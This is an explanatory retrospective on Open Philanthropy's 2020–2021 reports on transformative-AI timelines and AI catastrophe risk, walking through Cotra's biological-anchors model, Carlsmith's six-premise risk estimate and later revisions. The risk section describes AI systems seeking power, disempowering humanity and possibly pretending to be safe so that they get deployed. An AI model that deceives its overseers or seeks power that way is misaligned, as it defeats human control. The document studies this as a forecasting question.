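# How the 2020–2021 Open Philanthropy reports on AI timelines and AI risk have held up

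## The reports and what they forecast

Between 2020 and 2021, researchers at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, published several long reports on the future of artificial intelligence. They tried to estimate when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and how likely such AI is to lead to catastrophe. Their best-known estimates were a 50 percent chance that such AI would arrive by about 2050 and a risk of catastrophe of about 5 percent by 2070. The researchers have since revised their forecasts to earlier dates and higher risk, and six years of measurements are now available for several of the quantities they forecast.

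Ajeya Cotra, who had studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, wrote the main timeline report. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote one report on the computing power of the brain and another on the risk of catastrophe. Tom Davidson wrote about how to forecast AI from very little evidence and how AI might affect economic growth. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained his colleagues' technical work in a blog series for general readers.

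The timelines reports forecast when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Cotra quantified that effect in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, saying that the world economy doubles roughly every 25 years and that TAI would make it double every two and a half. The definition doesn't specify what the software looks like. Cotra said her colleagues wanted to avoid arguments over whether the system would be one program or many, or whether it could love, but she admitted that the result was rather abstract. Her own calculation therefore uses a narrower concept, a single trained model, similar in kind to the language model GPT-3, that is general enough for many copies working across the economy to bring about the change. Karnofsky's explainer, also called *Forecasting Transformative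 AI*, narrows the idea differently, to AI that can automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology.

### Why a funder wanted a date

Open Philanthropy gives money to many causes, and the case for putting more of it into AI depended on timing. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, and the organisation was already making grants on that assumption. Cotra told Filan that the important threshold was whether anyone could make a convincing case for a chance in the tens of percent within 10 to 20 years. If so, the funder could make quite specific bets, since it could probably name the institutions that would build the technology and the kind of architecture they would use. If transformative AI was not plausible within 30 years, she said, slower work such as programmes for high-school students would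 look better, because the people worth reaching would be the parents of future AI researchers.

Cotra also wanted to change how people talked about when human-level AI would arrive. She thought that people who knew so little should spread their probability more evenly, with a good deal of it between the dates favored by the two camps she described. One camp held that computers as powerful as a brain were already cheap, so human-level AI might come any day. The other held that deep learning, the current technique, would never produce it, and put the date some 70 years off.

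The table lists the reports and their main results. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary step of arithmetic, and researchers count computation in FLOP. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by 15 zeros.

| Author and date | Question | Headline answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2020 | How much computation would match the human brain? | About 1e15 FLOP per second |
| Cotra, September 2020 | When will training a transformative model become affordable? | Median of about 2050 |
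| Davidson, March 2021 | What chance of human-level AI follows from little more than the length and scale of the effort so far? | About 8 percent by 2036 |
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | How likely is an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI? | About 5 percent by 2070 |
| Davidson, June 2021 | Could AI push world economic growth above 30 percent a year by 2100? | Plausible, but far from certain |
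| Karnofsky, 2021 | When will transformative AI arrive, all things considered? | At least 10 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2060, two in three by 2100 |

Some of the six reports depend on others. Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain is an input to Cotra's model. Karnofsky's series, *Most Important Century*, devotes a chapter to that model, and in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he called it the biggest influence on his timelines apart from his trust in other people's judgement. So a mistake in one of Cotra's inputs would carry through to Karnofsky's series, the summary that most outsiders read. Davidson's March 2021 report is somewhat more independent. He asked what someone should believe if they knew when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it and that it had not yet succeeded, and his probabilities were lower than Cotra's.

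### How much computation the model needs

Forecasters have used the brain's computing power to predict AI since the 1990s. They estimated how fast the brain computes, looked up how quickly computers were getting cheaper, and expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain cost $1,000 or $10,000. This tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected to this method, telling Filan that a machine able to run a mind still needs the right program. In modern AI, finding that program means training, which costs vastly more than running the finished model. Her report tries to estimate the cost of that training.

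She began with the size of the model. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, each of which fires about once a second. If each firing amounts to between 1 and 10 FLOP, the brain performs roughly 1e15 FLOP per second. Some people expect a lot of hidden computation inside the neurons. Each neuron would have to do a great deal of it to change the total, because there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. Carlsmith examined the candidates for this hidden computation and found most of them implausible.

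Cotra then raised the figure by one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), to 1e16. She subtracted about one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, and added about two because human designs usually start out worse than nature's, as early cameras were worse than eyes.

The cost of training such a model comes from a formula. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wrote it as a product of three terms:

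training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of experience at human speed. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The expression in brackets is the number of examples the model must learn from, which grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters because α is about 0.8. K is about 1,700. H is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model must act, in subjective time, before it learns whether it did well. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a company.

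Cotra illustrates the formula with a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. A person needs about an hour, so H is 3,600 seconds. She assumed a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with F at 1e11 and about 3 billion parameters. The bracketed term is then about 65 billion examples, and the product is about 2e25 FLOP. (Her printed calculation has 1e11 where the parameter count belongs, but only 3 billion gives her total.) At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price she considered optimistic for 2020, the training run would cost $200 million. She thought this explained why nobody had trained such a model.

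H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She thought it could be anything from one second to several years, and because H multiplies everything else, that range alone spreads the result over about eight orders of magnitude. One argument for a long horizon is that a model that transforms the economy would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over whole lifetimes, and training might have to work on the same scale. But people can also reward a model immediately for steps that usually lead to good results, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. Long tasks also break down into short ones, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Cotra began the project leaning towards long horizons and ended it undecided. She wrote that differing intuitions about H explained much of the disagreement about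 timelines among the people she had talked to.

### The six anchors

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra made six guesses, each based on a biological quantity, and called them anchors. Each anchor is a wide probability distribution over the computation that training would have required with 2020 methods. The table gives the median of each distribution and the weight she assigned to it.

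| Anchor | Where the estimate comes from | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Model somewhat larger than a brain, feedback after about half a minute | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3e33 | 10% |
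| Neural network, medium horizon | The same large model, feedback after about nine hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same large model, feedback after about a year | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The two outermost anchors are simple to calculate. The lifetime anchor starts with a brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, which comes to 1e24 FLOP by the age of 32. That is ten times what the AI company DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system, which took more computation than any other training run of 2019. Cotra multiplied the figure by a thousand because AI models learn far less efficiently than children. She also reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already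 have bought it and grown rich. She therefore ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and lowered the probability of everything between there and 1e27 FLOP. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 1e28 FLOP.

For evolution she multiplied about 1e16 seconds since the first nervous systems by 1e25 FLOP per second across all the animals alive at a given time. The typical ancestor in this sum is a nematode worm. (Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 1e45 for this anchor and counts five anchors in all; the report has 1e41 and six.)

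Cotra presented the weights as judgements. She treated the long-horizon network as the naive default and thought it about 80 percent likely that this much computation or less would be enough, though she could see how someone might put the probability nearer one third. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because the shortcuts described above seemed likely to cut the naive requirement by two or three orders of magnitude, but less likely to cut it by five or six. She gave the genome anchor little weight because it would need a design quite unlike any that researchers had built. Starting from the anchor requiring the least computation, the cumulative weight passes one half inside the medium-horizon network, near 3e34 FLOP. At her 2020 price, that much computation would have cost more than three thousand times the yearly output of the world economy.

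### From computation to a date

Better algorithms reduce the computation required for the training run, while the amount of computation a project can afford, which is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, increases. The crossing date is the first year in which the largest project can afford the run.

Here is a toy version with round numbers that are not Cotra's. The requirement starts at 3e34 FLOP and falls tenfold per decade. The largest project spends $100 million in 2020, and both its budget and the computation a dollar buys grow tenfold per decade.

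| Year | Required FLOP | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3e34 | $100 million | 1e17 | 1e25 |
| 2030 | 3e33 | $1 billion | 1e18 | 1e27 |
| 2040 | 3e32 | $10 billion | 1e19 | 1e29 |
| 2050 | 3e31 | $100 billion | 1e20 | 1e31 |
| 2060 | 3e30 | $1 trillion | 1e21 | 1e33 |

In 2050 the project is still short by a factor of three. The gap shrinks a thousandfold per decade, so it closes about a year and a half later, in the second half of 2051.

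With the short-horizon anchor's 1e31 FLOP as the starting requirement, the crossing comes in 2040; with the evolution anchor's 1e41, it comes in about 2073. A difference of ten orders of magnitude between the anchors therefore shifts the date by only 33 years. The rates of change matter at least as much. If just one of the three trends ran at a hundredfold per decade instead of tenfold, the original crossing would come about eight years earlier, in late 2043. An error in a trend also compounds each year, unlike an error in an anchor.

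Unlike the toy model, Cotra's model uses distributions instead of single numbers, and its trends eventually slow down. Its probability for any given year is the share of the distribution over required computation that lies below the amount affordable that year. Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that even the evolution anchor underestimates the required computation, and she assumed no transformative AI this century in those cases. Her probability for 2100 therefore could not exceed 90 percent, regardless of budgets and chips.

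The resulting date is when training becomes affordable. *Grokking Bioanchors*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that the framework treats computation as a key bottleneck, so that a measurable quantity can substitute for a question that is hard to answer directly. Transformative AI could arrive later than that date, because a training run also needs suitable data and environments. It could also arrive sooner, if a collection of specialised systems changed the economy before any single model could. Cotra mentioned both possibilities to Filan but thought they were a smaller source of error than the model's own spread, which was about 22 orders of magnitude for the training requirement.

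In the forum post announcing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux", warned of possible errors, and asked readers not to share the graphs on social media. The report did not represent Open Philanthropy's view. In a later post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky wrote that he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out. An admiring commenter on Cotra's announcement compared the framework to a climate model because people who disliked her inputs could substitute their own and still use the structure. The commenter thought the computation requirement should be substantially lower than her estimate.

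### The risk report

Carlsmith's report of April 2021 starts where the timeline reports stop. It concerns power-seeking risk, the chance that misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose objectives have gone wrong in ways their makers did not intend, gain and keep power over humanity and so cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith confined himself to AI with three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as research or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out. And it understands the world well enough to see what holding power would let it do. He then broke the argument into six premises, all of them about the period up to 2070:

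1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, with damage of more than a trillion dollars between them.
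5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the ones before it hold, then multiplied the probabilities. The product can be small even when every premise is more likely than not. For example, six premises at a hypothetical 60 percent each give just under 5 percent. His own product was about 5 percent. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that reach the same end by a route outside the premises. He called the estimate subjective and highly unstable, and was willing to consider figures from 0.1 to 40 percent.

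### Why the picture looked moderate

Together, the reports describe a serious danger that is probably decades away and that humanity will probably avoid. Karnofsky gave even odds that transformative AI would not arrive before 2060, and a one-in-three chance that it would not arrive this century. Carlsmith put the chance of avoiding this particular disaster through 2070 at about 95 percent. A 5 percent risk of a permanent catastrophe is still enormous, and a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 was enough to justify spending money immediately. A funder could accept all these estimates without believing that disaster was likely or close.

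The forecasts also fell in the middle of other people's estimates. Cotra's median was between her two camps. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the existential risk from AI at 10 percent over the coming century, and a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers had a median of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome, with no date specified. The reports' long derivations, open spreadsheets and repeated warnings about uncertainty probably helped as well. Alexander, explaining Cotra's work to a wider audience in his 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, described it as closer to the establishment than to the contrarians.

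Some readers of the risk report who were already worried about AI questioned its 5 percent estimate for catastrophe. The estimate implied 95 percent confidence that no such catastrophe would happen, and they could not see what justified that confidence. Carlsmith answered that it is cautious to focus on the higher estimates, but that choosing what to focus on is different from stating a best guess. He saw risks both in lowering the number to avoid sounding alarmist and in raising it for safety's sake, and said he had tried to do neither.

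## How the timeline authors changed their dates

Cotra did most of the work on her report between May 2019 and July 2020. In August 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and explained why in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. Carlsmith was raising his estimate of the risk around the same time. Karnofsky later made a larger change. By December 2025 he thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would arrive by about 2031.

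| Transformative AI by | Cotra's view in 2020 | Cotra's view in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | – | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | – | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Cotra's forecast changed most for the near years. Her probability by 2036 more than doubled, while her probability by 2050 rose by only ten points. The rise from 10 to 60 percent now takes 24 years, from about 2026 to 2050, compared with 32 years in her 2020 forecast, from about 2032 to 2064.

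Cotra measured the size of the change by comparing odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For transformative AI by 2036 she calculated:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 0.538 / 0.176 ≈ 3

By Bayes' rule, new odds equal old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. For Cotra's 2036 update that ratio is 3, so what she had learned since 2020 would have to be three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. For 2050, the ratio is only 1.5.

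She counted both new observations and further thinking in that factor of three. She could not have used evidence that arrived after 2020, but she could in principle have already reached the conclusions that came from thinking longer. Those conclusions therefore count against the 2020 estimate even when it is judged by what was known at the time.

### Seven reasons for earlier dates

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first four came mainly from thinking more about the question, the next two from events since 2020, and the last from correcting a mistaken input.

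Cotra's first reason for shortening her timeline was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Many copies of it would work as extra scientists and speed up technological progress. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of the work of machine-learning researchers and engineers, because it would help build the better AI that automates the rest of science. For example, if people were ten years away from working out how to build an AI scientist, AI developers that sped up the field tenfold would cut that to one year.

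Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so Cotra lowered her estimates of both the model's size and its effective horizon length. In her 2020 formula, a model one-tenth the size takes about 1/63 as much computation to train, because it uses a tenth of the computation per second and needs about a sixth as many examples.

Cotra was nominally still forecasting the same event, which she had described to Filan as the economy growing ten times faster. A company could have AI run its research before that happened, so her earlier date depends on the wider effects following quickly. Some readers doubted that they would. One argued that computation limits frontier research at least as much as labour does, and that replacing all the people would not make the computers any faster. Another expected automated search to find easy improvements, such as small changes to a model's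 architecture, but thought automated science would require something more. When a reader asked whether automating AI research would require a sudden leap in intelligence, Cotra said no, because coding models already did a little of the work and she expected later ones to do more and more of it, perhaps quite rapidly.

She also came to think that long-horizon training might be unnecessary. She had raised her median horizon to several subjective hours because she thought models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Training a model to learn new skills is called meta-learning, and the next two years produced little evidence that it could be done without a lot of compute for skills that take a person hours or days. But Cotra decided that the first transformative models could manage without meta-learning of this kind, because a model can become good at programming even if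 it learns inefficiently. Developers have a huge stock of code to train on and can record engineers at work. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it.

Cotra rejected two results that other people cited as evidence that meta-learning takes little compute. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples, but a person does that almost immediately, so it was not the slow kind of learning she meant. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, took a couple of hours per game to learn facts such as which way the paddle moves, which she thought would take a person perhaps 15 to 60 seconds. She would have accepted a model that trained on many video games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours.

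As short horizons came to look more plausible, Cotra gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain could be transformative. Her short-horizon anchor had spread the horizon evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds. A language model is at the bottom of that range, so training it takes roughly 30 times less computation than the midpoint implies. She still expected developers to add other kinds of training, but thought these would need far less data.

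The fourth reason was feedback between AI and the research that produces it. The 2020 model extended trends in hardware, algorithms and spending, and Cotra admitted that she hadn't put much thought into them. She now wanted to connect the speed of progress to the money and labour going into research. Profitable AI products would attract more investment, and AI systems would take over parts of the research before they were transformative. Both would push progress above the historical trend. Davidson published a full model of this idea in 2023.

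Events had a smaller influence. Cotra's model had assumed an 80 percent chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually work, at a large but not astronomical cost. Deep learning didn't stall over the next two years, which made her modestly more confident that scaling would work. AI systems also improved faster than forecasters had predicted on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Her framework offered little guidance on what scores to expect, because it compares models with brains by size, and nobody knows how well a mouse could write code after thousands of years of breeding for programming. She treated the surprise as a reason for earlier dates but was unsure how far to move them. A reader replied that two of the four benchmarks accounted for most of the surprise, and that the record scores on both came from fairly simple methods and massive computation.

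Finally, Cotra had underestimated FLOP per dollar in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, so she raised the starting point and left the growth rate unchanged. None of her seven reasons was a new measurement of algorithmic progress, though a reader had asked her about its rate in 2022. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later identified that input as the model's worst error.

### Reasons for later dates

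Some of what Cotra had learned pointed to later dates. In 2022 a paper on a language model called Chinchilla concluded that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needs ten times the data, instead of about six times as in Cotra's formula. Because she kept her brain-based estimate of the model's size, more data meant more computation for training and a later date.

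This puzzled several readers, because Chinchilla was a more efficient way to train and nobody had to use it. They disagreed about what to hold fixed. The new rule increases the computation needed to train a transformative model if the model must have a certain number of parameters and is trained in the most efficient way for that number, but reduces it if the model must reach a certain level of performance. One reader also questioned using the brain to estimate model size. An animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in information faster, so evolution may have favored large brains that learn from little data. A much smaller model trained on plenty of data might then match a person, in which case Cotra's calculation starts from too large a model. Another reader worried that the data would run out, since one estimate put public text at 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of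 words), while Cotra's median transformative model needed 22 trillion data points.

Cotra was also somewhat surprised that so few companies were making money from language models for more than novelty uses. She had expected assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that people liked more than Codex, OpenAI's product at the time. Either the models were less impressive than she had thought, or turning their abilities into economic value was harder. One reader suggested that large companies were holding products back for fear of scandal. That explanation soon stopped being convincing, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

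Overall, she found the reasons for later dates much weaker than those for earlier ones. She still rejected some ideas that often go with short timelines. She did not expect a sudden jump in ability from the discovery of some deep core of intelligence, and she put the chance that transformative AI would cost less than $10 billion to train at about 15 percent.

Neither list included regulation. Cotra's 2020 report had left out external events that might halt research, and a reader pointed out that if governments delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that ignored that possibility would look bad.

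### The fall after 2040

Cotra's new probabilities rise by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, and then by only one point a year in the 2040s. A reader objected to so sharp a slowdown. Her estimates leave a 50 percent chance that transformative AI has not arrived by 2040, and only 10 of those 50 points fall before 2050. Someone who reached 2040 without it would therefore have to give it just a 20 percent chance of arriving in the next ten years. Another reader calculated that someone who reached 2036 without it would have to give it a 23 percent chance of arriving in only four years.

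Cotra thought her numbers would probably shift if she reflected more, but she defended the general pattern. She argued that spending on training was growing fast because it was still low. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep multiplying their budgets, so each further year would add less to the probability. The reader agreed that growth had to slow at some point, but replied that her numbers made sense only if she was quite sure it would slow right around 2040. Anyone uncertain about the year should spread the slowdown over many years, which makes the probability curve smoother. The reader seems to be right, but the point mostly affects the probability after 2040, and the reader's own median was only a little earlier than hers.

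Cotra's yearly probabilities also dip in the early years. She gave 10 percent by about 2026, only five points more by 2030, and then another 20 points by 2036. Someone, apparently Cotra, conceded in a reply to readers that the 10 percent looked a bit high for 2026 and might belong in 2027 or 2028.

### The incentive to update sluggishly

Cotra suspected that her situation biased her, most importantly toward changing her forecast too little. If a forecaster publishes a date and then changes it a lot, people may conclude that the first forecast was unreasonable. A small change does less damage to the forecaster's reputation and preserves some chance of getting credit if the original view turns out to be right. Cotra thought she might be making this calculation unconsciously.

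She also saw pressures towards earlier dates. Most of the people around her already felt that AI was coming soon, and that belief justified the careers they had chosen. Her own choices since 2020 looked better on her new dates than on her old ones. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although she thought nearly everyone outside her circle, including economists and machine-learning researchers, would have called them too short. She noticed that she was less curious about their objections than she should have been. Her acknowledgements fit this description, as she thanked the researcher Carl Shulman for discussions behind three of her four main reasons and Kokotajlo, who has long had earlier dates than hers, for discussions behind one.

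Cotra's revisions since 2022 have mostly gone in the same direction, which is weak evidence that she responds too slowly to news. Forecasters who respond fully to each piece of news should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since if they could, they should make it now. Forecasters who respond only partly leave some of each change for later, so their revisions keep going the same way. But a run of surprising progress or steady pressure from friends would produce the same pattern.

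### Later dates for other milestones

Most of Cotra's dates after 2022 refer to milestones other than transformative AI. She has warned that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

| When | Milestone | Cotra's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Transformative AI | 50% by about 2040 |
| November 2023 | AI can do 99 percent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely | 50% within 13 years, so by about 2036 |
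| After the 2023 dialogue | A milestone weaker than transformative AI | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2031 or 2032 |
| January 2026 | Near-full automation of AI research | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Plausible within 5 to 10 years |

The 2023 estimate comes from *AI Timelines*, a dialogue between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone was 4 years and Erdil's was 40, though each of the three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Cotra's estimate is the easiest of her later dates to compare with her report, because in 2020 she had imagined a transformative model as one that could do almost all remote work. By roughly that standard, her median moved about 14 years earlier in three years. A later commenter on *AI Timelines*, whose 2023 dates had been slightly earlier than Cotra's, had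 since moved about halfway to Kokotajlo's view. The commenter thought Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024, but that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's scenario.

The estimate of 2031 or 2032 comes from Cotra's reply to a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. She said her dates were now about a year later than his at the 25 percent mark and one or two years later at the median. Her 2020 model had given about 5 percent by 2028 and 9 to 11 percent by 2031 or 2032, so the new probabilities are around five times higher. This comparison is rough, because Greenblatt's milestone was easier to reach than transformative AI, which exaggerates the change, and the 2020 figures gave the probability that training would be affordable, not that a model would be finished, which understates it.

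In January 2026 Cotra defined AI research as fully automated if the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent. That month, in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she proposed a different milestone, a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In an interview for Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she called this "more likely than not within 10 years". She also called it a late milestone, one that AI would seemingly have to reach before it could drive humanity extinct. It probably requires more than doing remote jobs, because the systems would also have to keep power plants and factories running. Her forecast is therefore more aggressive than the one she gave in 2023.

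By March, Cotra thought her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She had by then joined METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Her more recent forecast is available only second-hand, in *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an unsigned web summary of a Redwood Research post. According to the summary, she expects "AI research parity" in early 2030, meaning that a company would be better off dismissing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020.

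### Karnofsky's revision

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of Cotra's method, started a thread called *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that late dates and low risk estimates had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. Karnofsky evidently wrote one of the replies, since its writer had overseen the organisation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 and gave Karnofsky's 2021 forecasts as his own.

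In 2021 Karnofsky had given a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2060. He now put the chance above 50 percent by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so". If his earlier probability for 2036 was 10 percent, the lowest figure his 2021 forecast allowed, his odds for that year rose from 1:9 to better than 1:1, more than a ninefold increase. Cotra's 2022 update tripled her odds for 2036.

Karnofsky also said in 2021 that he could sympathise with someone who gave 40 or 50 percent by 2036, but would have a hard time seeing where anyone above 50 percent was coming from. He meant that range to allow for reasonable disagreement, and his present view is outside it. This counts against the 2021 forecast more than the change in the median alone.

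Unlike Cotra, he did not list reasons for the change. He accepted that his old dates might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the update had been. In his defence, he said he knew of very few people whose comparably specific forecasts now looked more accurate, though he credited Kokotajlo with having been more correct in an earlier exchange between them. He also argued that decisions can be good even when the forecast behind them is mediocre. A 10 to 50 percent chance by 2036 had seemed to him plenty to justify urgent action, and between 2016 and 2022 he had spent considerable time on what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained.

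Another commenter in the thread, who defended Cotra's method as the least bad available, thought her dates had been too late mainly because she left out the speed-up that AI would bring before it became transformative. An engineer on Davidson's model recalled that its basic argument, which includes that speed-up, was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Someone at Open Philanthropy had therefore worked out much of the correction within about 15 months of Cotra's report.

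## How the risk estimate rose from 5 percent to more than 10 percent

In May 2022, three months before Cotra published her new dates, Carlsmith raised his estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. His first premise was a timeline forecast that drew on his colleagues' work, so expecting AI sooner could explain part of the rise. It could explain all of it only if earlier AI also made the later steps of his argument more likely.

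### The six probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a probability for each of six premises, conditional on the earlier ones being true. The table shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Main reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
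| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised tools may do the same work |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove most of the power-seeking |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents should come first and prompt a response |
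| 5. This grows until humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5.4% | People may still contain the problem |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

The first three premises account for most of the estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe. *AI Probability Trees*, a reader's summary of the report, converts the report's probabilities into separate outcomes. In 35 percent of cases nobody can build the systems, in 13 percent people could build them but don't, and in 31 percent safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones. In these cases, which total 79 percent, the problem Carlsmith feared mostly doesn't arise. In another 15 percent it does, but the damage stays below a trillion dollars or people regain control afterwards.

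Even in 2021, Carlsmith's estimates implied about a 25 percent chance of catastrophe (65% × 40% × 95%) if his first three premises all held, meaning that people had strong reasons to build these systems and safe ones were much harder to make. His overall estimate was low because he thought the three premises would probably not all hold.

Carlsmith found the third premise the hardest to judge. A system that would never seek power under any circumstances seemed very difficult to build, at least with methods like today's, which select for good behaviour without directly controlling a system's objectives. But developers need only a system that behaves well on the inputs it actually receives, and they can also limit its abilities and monitor it. For the premise to hold, a dangerous system must also look good enough to deploy. It might do so by pretending to be safe, which Carlsmith considered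 possible but "a fairly specific behavior". Developers might also deploy a system they had doubts about because it was profitable or a competitor was about to do the same.

Carlsmith also tried to allow for two general doubts. He thought that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed AI risk with already worried about it.

### The reason he gave

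Carlsmith announced the revision in a short note added to the abstract, the introduction and the section on probabilities. In the abstract he wrote that "since making this report public in April 2021, my estimate here has gone up", and that it was now above 10 percent. He gave no reason or upper limit in any of the three places. In the section on probabilities he added that his probabilities had shifted, but he kept the 2021 values and did not say which had changed, so readers can't reconstruct the new estimate premise by premise.

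Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5.1 percent to more than 10 percent in the note, so it at least roughly doubled. The new estimate is also above the range he reported in 2021, when he said his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

In 2023 he wrote that he had realised fairly soon after publishing the report that 5 percent was too low. He had given a 65 percent chance that the relevant systems would exist by 2070, so an overall risk of 5 percent meant a risk of only about 8 percent if they did exist. That implied he would be 92 percent sure things would turn out fine even when facing machines, possibly billions of them, that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion. When he imagined this situation, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He also thought he should trust his future self more than his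 present one, because his future self would have seen more of the evidence.

Carlsmith could have done this consistency check before publishing, since it involves no new observation and no new argument about any particular premise. Like the conclusions Cotra reached by thinking longer, it counts against the original estimate even by the standards of 2021. Carlsmith accepted this, saying that maybe the evidence since 2021 had been worrying enough to justify more than doubling his estimate, but that he might simply have been wrong.

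He blamed the mistake partly on how abstract the danger had felt. For years he accepted the arguments without feeling afraid, and he took his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be weak. He later thought that people's instincts are a poor basis for anticipating things they have never seen, so he gave his own less weight. He credited Kokotajlo with pointing out some of this years earlier.

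It is odd to base a probability on an expected feeling, as Carlsmith himself acknowledged. He gave the example of someone afraid of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane is in the air but shouldn't raise the estimate now. He thought AI was different, but called this a judgement call. Still, the inconsistency he noticed is real. Someone who would put the risk at 20 percent on seeing such systems, and who thinks there is a 65 percent chance they will arrive, should already put the risk at 13 percent at least.

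### How much earlier AI explains

The 2021 numbers show how far a change in timelines could have moved the estimate.

| Change to the 2021 probabilities | Resulting risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| First premise raised from 65% to 75% | 5.9% |
| First premise certain | 7.9% |
| First two premises certain | 9.9% |
| Third premise alone raised from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| First five premises raised to 75, 85, 50, 70 and 50% | 10.6% |

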